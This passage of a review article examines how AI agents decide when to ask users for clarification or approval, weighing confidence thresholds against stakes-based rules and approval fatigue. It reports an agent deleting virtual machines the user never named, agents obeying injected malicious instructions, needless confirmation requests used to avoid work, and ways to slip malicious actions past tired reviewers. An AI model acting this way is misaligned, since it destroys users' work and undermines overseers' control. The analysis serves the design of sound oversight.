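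The estimate has three weaknesses. It counts a step as faulty if GPT-4o gave it a low score, and the agent had trained on GPT-4o's scores. The tasks also mix very easy steps, such as opening an app, with much harder ones, so a confidence score can do well by being higher on the easy kinds. Finally, the estimate covers single steps, but a task succeeds only if every step is right, so the split for whole tasks could be different.

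### Recognising situations that call for a question

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, criticise OS-Kairos's threshold because when a low score interrupts the task, the user doesn't learn what the problem is. Their agent, VeriOS, instead classifies each screen, looking for four kinds of situation that call for a question: something has gone wrong on the device, the next action is sensitive (such as sharing the user's location), the request lacks information, or several options fit the request equally well. In any of these, the agent writes a question and uses the answer to choose its action, so the user doesn't have to operate the screen.

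The training data contained two examples for each screenshot. In the first, the agent had to name the situation and write the question. In the second, it received the question and a person's answer and had to produce the action. Keeping the two examples next to each other worked best for the smaller model, which chose the right action on 57.2% of test screens, compared with 41.2% when the researchers shuffled the examples.

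The table shows the share of correct actions for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, before and after this training.

| Situation (test screens) | 7B, before | 7B, VeriOS | 32B, before | 32B, VeriOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several options fit (42) | 2.4% | 45.2% | 9.5% | 45.2% |
| Missing information (14) | 0% | 71.4% | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| Device problem (22) | 0% | 77.3% | 36.4% | 81.8% |
| Sensitive action (27) | 44.4% | 81.5% | 77.8% | about 93% |
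| Normal screen (82) | 37.8% | 47.6% | 61.0% | 69.5% |

(The numbers of screens follow from the percentages.)

On the 105 screens where the agent should ask a question, accuracy rose from 12% to 65% for the smaller model and from 33% to 69% for the larger one. It also rose by 9 or 10 points on normal screens, where there is nothing to ask. That gain must come from the training itself, and some of the gain on the 105 screens probably does too.

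The rest comes from both better timing and extra information. When VeriOS asked a question, it received an answer that an annotator had written in advance, while the untrained models received none. If the user hasn't told the agent which of two orders to cancel, even a perfect agent can only guess without an answer. A fair test would give the untrained model the same answers on the screens that call for a question, and also on an equal number of random screens. The paper includes neither comparison, but it does report that adding correct question-and-answer pairs to the untrained models' prompts on normal screens lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 37.8% to 30.5% and left the 32B model's unchanged. Unnecessary questions can therefore reduce accuracy as well as waste the user's time.

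VeriOS identified the situation correctly on 80.2% of screens in its 7B version and 74.9% in its 32B version, compared with 46.5% to 61.0% for the existing models. So although the larger version was better at choosing actions, it was worse at identifying when to ask. Wu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning and report overall accuracies of 65.4% and 73.8%. These totals don't match the results for the separate situations, which imply about 58% and 70%, so the extra stage may have added only about one percentage point.

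Each of these tests scores a single step. They don't show whether VeriOS completes more tasks, or how many questions it would ask in ordinary use, where far fewer than half the screens are likely to require a question.

### Acting, asking or requesting a takeover

A robot may understand a request and still be unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), that distinguishes this case from an unclear request.

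The robot's control model proposes ten movements. A second model predicts what the camera would see after each one, and a VLM describes the predicted results, such as "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Another VLM compares the descriptions with the user's instruction. Conformal prediction gives a set of suitable options, which can include "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control, and later learns from the person's corrections.

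The VLM was overconfident when the researchers asked it directly for the probability of each option. They therefore had it list the user's possible intentions *θ* first. With *L* as the instruction and *ℓ* as the descriptions, the probability of option *y* is

$$P(y \mid \ell, L) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \ell, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L).$$

Suppose a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidate movements would put it in the right-hand hole. The VLM strongly favours the right-hand hole when asked directly, but gives more probability to "none of the above" when it has to consider that the user may be left-handed.

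The researchers ran tests on one simulated task and two tasks with a real robot arm, each with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The "uncalibrated" column gives results for an earlier method in which a VLM also chooses among the movements but never asks a person.

| Task | Instructions | Control model alone | Uncalibrated VLM | UPS | UPS after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
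| | ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |
| Cup in a bin | clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| | ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block in a hole | clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| | ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

With clear instructions, UPS and the uncalibrated method differed by one trial in each task. With ambiguous instructions, UPS succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the uncalibrated method in 23. It is encouraging that the benefit appeared where a question could supply missing information. But asking at random would also have cleared up some of the ambiguous instructions, and Yuan and colleagues did not test how many.

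UPS needed a person for fewer steps than two other ways of deciding when a person should take control. In the first, a person watches constantly and steps in when they see fit. In the second, the robot hands over control when several copies of its control model disagree. In the cup task, UPS needed a person for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% for the first method and 16% for the second. The figures, in the same order, were 5%, 6% and 26% in the block task, and about 6%, 20% and 27% in simulation. These percentages understate how much of a person's time UPS takes, because they count a clarifying question as a single step, however long the user takes to read and answer it.

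Every method received the same number of corrected attempts for retraining. In the cup task, UPS then succeeded in 80–90% of trials and the other two methods in 40–55%. But the systems were not otherwise equal, because UPS could still compare ten movements and ask questions, and the other two apparently could do neither.

### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

An agent can also get better at asking without completing more tasks. Matsnev had agents rate their confidence in the action separately from the incompleteness of the request, and compared this method with two that use a single confidence score. One of them discards the score after each step, and the other keeps it in the agent's history. The agents worked from text, not images, and some of the five models can't accept images.

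In the two sets of tasks designed to test clarification, about half the requests lacked a detail. If the agent asked about one of these requests, it received the full version and carried on. The table shows results averaged over the five models. F1 combines the two columns before it, and a perfect score is 1.

| Tasks and method | Questions about incomplete requests | Incomplete requests that led to a question | F1 | Tasks completed |
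|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, one score | 26% | 14% | 0.18 | 10.0% |
| Shopping, one score kept in history | 27% | 19% | 0.21 | 7.9% |
| Shopping, separate ratings | 45% | 48% | 0.46 | 10.3% |
| Household, one score | 72% | 34% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| Household, one score kept in history | 71% | 41% | 0.50 | 41.1% |
| Household, separate ratings | 71% | 70% | 0.68 | 37.3% |

Separate ratings gave the best F1 on both sets, but these gains are less impressive when compared with asking at random. Half the requests were incomplete, so about 50% of random questions would be about an incomplete request. In the shopping tasks, that share was only 45% with the best method. In the household tasks, it was 71–72% with all three methods, much better than chance. Separate ratings didn't raise the household share, so their higher F1 came from asking more often. An agent that asked about every request would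 get an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the shopping results and almost equal to the best household result.

The extra questions also did not lead to more completed tasks. Average success across the study's five sets of tasks was 28.6% with a single score and 27.0% with separate ratings, a difference small enough to be chance. Matsnev suspects the longer prompt is the cause. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to its action.

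Stated confidence in the action was too high with all three methods, and GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Confidence was often still useful for ranking runs by how likely they were to succeed. On the original versions of the shopping and household tasks, which have no deliberately incomplete requests, GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step separated its successful runs from its failed ones with an AUROC of 0.81–0.95. The AUROC was 0.46–0.89 on the shopping tasks designed to test clarification and 0.42–0.73 on a set of simulated websites. However, it is usually too late to ask by the last step.

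Combining the confidence scores from every step seemed to work even better on the original household tasks because failed runs had more steps, and the geometric mean of the scores reflected the number of steps. This mean had an AUROC of up to 0.96, but the AUROC was still 0.92–0.94 when Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers.

### How much comes from asking at the right moment?

None of the three studies whose agents see images includes a baseline that gets the same amount of help at random steps. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) does, but its agents work from text and, as in SafeGround's handover, the helper is a larger model.

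In their method, a smaller model, Qwen3-80B, proposes each action, and the program measures uncertainty by averaging the negative log-probability of the action's tokens. If the average is above a threshold, the larger model chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold so that the agent called the larger model five times per task on average. The random baseline called it at each step with a fixed probability, chosen to give the same average number of calls.

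| Tasks and helper | Small model alone | Help at random steps | Help when uncertain | Helper alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Household tasks, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Grid puzzles, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Help at random steps produced 70–79% of the gain in these comparisons, and timing produced the other 21–30%. In the first row, timing added 3.8 points with a standard error of about 3 points, so its true contribution could be close to zero or twice as large. Timing helped in all three rows, but all three use the same small model and two use the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

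There is therefore strong evidence that help raises success, but much weaker evidence that confidence is a good guide to when to ask for it. Timing accounts for perhaps a quarter of the gain for these text agents. The estimate of 60% for OS-Kairos suggests that timing can matter more when an agent has trained on scored examples and the hard steps are easy to recognise. Nobody appears to have directly measured timing's share of the gain for agents that work from screenshots and ask a person.

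In the household tasks, most calls for help came late, after the small model had already gone wrong and become steadily less certain, so better timing may still be possible. Help is much less useful once the agent has done something it can't undo, so Lin and colleagues argue that a good uncertainty measure should also give a warning while the agent can still recover. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) points out that ReDAct's threshold also lacks a statistical guarantee, but a guarantee on the error rate would not make the calls come earlier.

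Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, measure the value of each moment directly. Whenever an agent is about to use a tool, their program flips a coin to decide whether the action goes through a review first. With *Y*(1) as the final outcome if a review takes place now, *Y*(0) as the outcome if it doesn't, and *H* as everything observed so far, the value of a review is

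$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid H\,\big].$$

Because a coin flip decides whether an action is reviewed, a researcher can compare, for example, reviewed order cancellations with unreviewed ones and attribute the difference in success to the review. A review can change everything the agent does afterwards, so the effects of single reviews can't be added together. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate separately what would happen if every cancellation were reviewed. In simulated customer service, reviews raised success for several kinds of order handling. On a second benchmark, the effect depended on the agent and the skill the task required, and some reviews may have made the outcome worse.

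## Should low confidence or high stakes trigger the question?

Few developers can run a randomised experiment on every kind of action, so most need a simpler rule for when an agent should ask a person. The agent could ask whenever its confidence is low, or before any high-stakes or irreversible action, however confident it is. It could also combine the two rules by requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher.

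The best argument for relying on confidence is that people have little attention to spare. If an agent would get 999 of 1,000 routine orders right, asking before every purchase would interrupt the user 999 times unnecessarily for one chance to catch a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats attention as a scarce resource and recommends saving it for decisions that need human judgement. A confidence rule can also catch mistakes in actions that look harmless. For example, opening the wrong one of two orders may lead the agent to cancel the wrong order several steps later.

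The best argument for relying on stakes is that models can be confidently wrong. On WorldVQA, at least 44% of Gemini 3 Pro's most confident answers were wrong. A rule based on stakes ignores stated confidence and may need few questions. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking about those would mean about eight questions per thousand actions. A shopping agent would probably have to ask more often, though. Nearly half of the classified actions were in software engineering, and some mistakes are expensive even when they can be undone.

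Both rules are special cases of the cost rule, in which the agent asks when *p* < *h* − *c*/*L*. If every mistake costs the same, only confidence matters. If confidence says nothing about which actions are right, the best estimate of *p* is the agent's overall accuracy *a*, and the agent should ask when

$$L > \frac{c}{h-a}.$$

With *h* = 0.98, *c* = 2 minutes and *a* = 0.95, that means asking whenever a mistake would waste more than about 67 minutes. The combined rule uses both confidence and stakes. Anthropic likewise divides the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do.

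### When the confidence is wrong

Suppose an agent takes four kinds of action equally often. A mistake wastes 10 minutes in two of them and 100 minutes in the other two. Within each pair, the agent is right 90% of the time on one kind and 99% on the other. With the same *h* and *c*, the combined rule's threshold is 0.78 for the 10-minute pair and 0.96 for the 100-minute pair. The table gives the total expected loss, in minutes, from one action of each kind.

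| When the agent asks | Confidence is calibrated (0.90 or 0.99) | Agent always states 0.99 | Agent always states 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.95 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 12.4 |
| A mistake would cost 100 minutes | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Confidence below *h* − *c*/*L* | 6.1 | 12.1 | 9.1 |

With calibrated confidence, the combined rule does best because the agent asks only about the high-stakes action that it gets right 90% of the time. If the agent always states 0.99, it never asks, even before deleting every file on a computer, because the threshold can't rise above *h*, which is 0.98. If it always states 0.90, it asks about both high-stakes actions, as it would under the stakes rule.

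A developer can protect against overconfidence by requiring the agent to ask before a fixed list of high-stakes actions and using its confidence to decide when to ask about the rest. In this example, that rule loses 9.1 minutes in both columns. This is 3 minutes worse than the combined rule if confidence is calibrated and 3 minutes better if the agent always states 0.99. The list is therefore worth having if the developer thinks the agent is more likely to always state 0.99 than to be calibrated.

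Drawing up the list is hard because people may disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers who labelled 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (Fleiss' kappa = 0.52). Human reviewers might agree more or less.

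Turan also used a set of mostly hard cases to test an automated guard that gave each action a risk score. The penalty for running a forbidden action without asking was 50 times the penalty for a needless question. Asking about almost every action gave the lowest total penalty, because the penalties were so unequal and the score separated safe actions from dangerous ones poorly.

### Mistakes that confidence cannot catch

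Even perfectly calibrated confidence can't reveal a deception the agent can't see. Suppose 10,000 order pages look identical, but on ten of them someone has changed what the buttons do. An agent that is wrong on those ten and right on the rest is perfectly calibrated if it states 0.999 confidence on every page. It will then ask about either every page or none, depending on whether the threshold for asking is above or below 0.999. Running the agent again doesn't help, because it starts from the same misleading image each time. An attacker can also make such pages more common after the developer has calibrated the agent, which would make its confidence too high on average.

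A misread instruction can have the same effect without an attacker. In an example from Anthropic, a user tells an agent to "organize my files" and the agent deletes what it takes to be duplicates, though the user never wanted it to delete anything. The agent may be 99% sure that the files are duplicates, and right about that, but even calibrated confidence that they are duplicates doesn't measure whether the user wants them deleted.

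OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a similar case from use by OpenAI's own staff. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files, without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI doesn't report how confident the model was, so we can't tell whether a confidence threshold would have caught this. A program that allowed deletions only on the machines the user had named would have blocked the deletions.

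A stakes rule can also fail if the agent judges the stakes. If a page labels its purchase button "View details", an agent that believes the label won't know it is making a purchase, so it won't ask. OpenAI tells developers to enforce limits in their own program as well as in the model's instructions, and not to treat on-screen text as permission. In one of its sample programs, ordinary code finds the one control that the agent may click and refuses clicks anywhere else. It checks again just before clicking, in case the page has changed. This protection doesn't depend on what the model believes, but the developer must know in advance which controls are safe.

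Asking the user may not correct the mistake either. If the agent asks "Shall I cancel the headphones?" when it is about to press "Cancel order", the user will say yes. To catch the error, the user has to see the screen or the exact action, not just the agent's description of it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks that exploit this weakness by showing human reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

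Separate checks on an agent's actions can help when its confidence is not a useful signal. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to place hidden malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access, and in 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review checked its actions.

### What developers require now

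OpenAI's rules for computer use depend on the type of action. Its guide tells developers to get the user's confirmation before the agent buys something, sends data, deletes things or does anything else that is hard to undo. Entering private details in a form counts as sending data, even before the agent submits it. OpenAI also gives the model a confirmation policy in its instructions, and developers can supply their own. In OpenAI's tests of these confirmations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmations. If a score is the share of cases handled correctly, the model mishandled about one financial transaction in 50.

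OpenAI also treats needless questions as a fault. The GPT-5.4 system card includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tracks. One test for GPT-5.6 checks whether the model avoids work by asking for permission it doesn't need.

According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users can decide which actions need approval, for example by always allowing Claude to read a calendar but requiring approval before it sends an invitation. Anthropic also trains Claude to pause when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of "some calibration", but warns that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. An agent could ask more often on hard tasks and still fail to ask at the particular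 steps it gets wrong.

Many of Claude's pauses have little to do with possible mistakes. Claude paused most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of pauses. It paused to clarify vague requests in another 13% and to get approval before acting in 11%. A confidence score for the next action would not necessarily have prompted any of these pauses.

None of these documents from OpenAI and Anthropic tells developers to measure confidence and ask when it falls below a threshold. Google's example replies give no number for confidence. Microsoft comes closest to the combined rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft, in its response to a US government consultation, argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. The report doesn't describe a way to measure that uncertainty.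 Anthropic notes that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare how reliably agents communicate their uncertainty, which may be one reason companies rely on lists of actions.

### How people answer

All the calculations so far assume that the user answers correctly 98% of the time. The best available evidence on approval prompts suggests a far lower figure for catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts for individual and team subscribers. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. That approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

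Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it did nothing dangerous. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

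The check caught 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught only 6 that the check let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the study supported a change the company wanted to make. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters for any comparison with people. The experiment also used text commands in a coding tool. A user choosing between "Cancel order" and "Cancel item" on a screenshot needs no technical knowledge and may well do better.

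Even with these doubts, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that human approval looks unreliable. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. An automated check that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands is not enough by itself when one mistake can do serious damage.

The form of the question may also matter. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

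With experience, many users stop approving each action and instead step in when they see a problem. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Anthropic interprets both increases as a sign of active monitoring, and argues against rules that would require approval of every action. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

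### What a needless question costs

Approval fatigue means that people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reduces the value of necessary questions. Let *d* be the chance that a user rejects a wrong action. If rejecting it prevents the whole loss, and the user always approves right actions, a question prevents an expected loss of

$$(1-p)\,d\,L.$$

Suppose an action is right 90% of the time and wastes 100 minutes when it is wrong. Asking the user first prevents an average loss of 9.8 minutes if the user catches 98% of mistakes. That falls to 1.7 minutes at the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session, and to half a minute at the 5% they caught later.

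An underconfident agent can therefore make a system less safe as well as slower. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 4 of them wrong, and a good confidence score ranks 3 of the 4 mistakes among the 20 least confident actions. If the user catches 17% of mistakes in the first 50 questions and 5% after that, asking about those 20 actions catches 0.51 mistakes on average. An agent that reports low confidence for every action asks 200 questions. If its mistakes are spread evenly, the user catches only 0.32 mistakes on average, despite being asked about all 4.

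Turan reaches a similar result in a simulation. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when asking about everything |
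|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the result follows largely from the assumed fatigue, and the simulated reviewer never recovers by taking a break. But the simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, and Anthropic's testers were far from perfect. In the same simulation, with fatigue starting after 25 reviews, an attacker could hide one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time, while a guard that sent 26% of them still stopped it every time.

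Some users respond to repeated questions by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so users in those sessions wouldn't see even a well-timed question.

Asking very rarely can also leave people less able to answer well. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that people who supervise reliable automation lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. A user who hasn't looked at an agent's work for a month may be poorly prepared to answer its one important question. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and regular practice without AI, as well as fewer and better-chosen questions.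 They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment used a similar method, which a developer could use to estimate *d* instead of assuming it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge workers' performance.

Approvals from tired users can also make the agent's confidence scores too high. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, and it learns to write plans that are easy to approve. Calibration can fail in a similar way if the developer treats approval as proof that an action was right. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are wrong, and users reject 13.6% of those and approve everything else. They then approve 98.6% of all actions, and recalibrating on their answers would raise the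 agent's average confidence to 98.6% when its accuracy is 90%. If the agent asks only when its confidence is below 0.96, it would stop asking about many of the actions it gets wrong.
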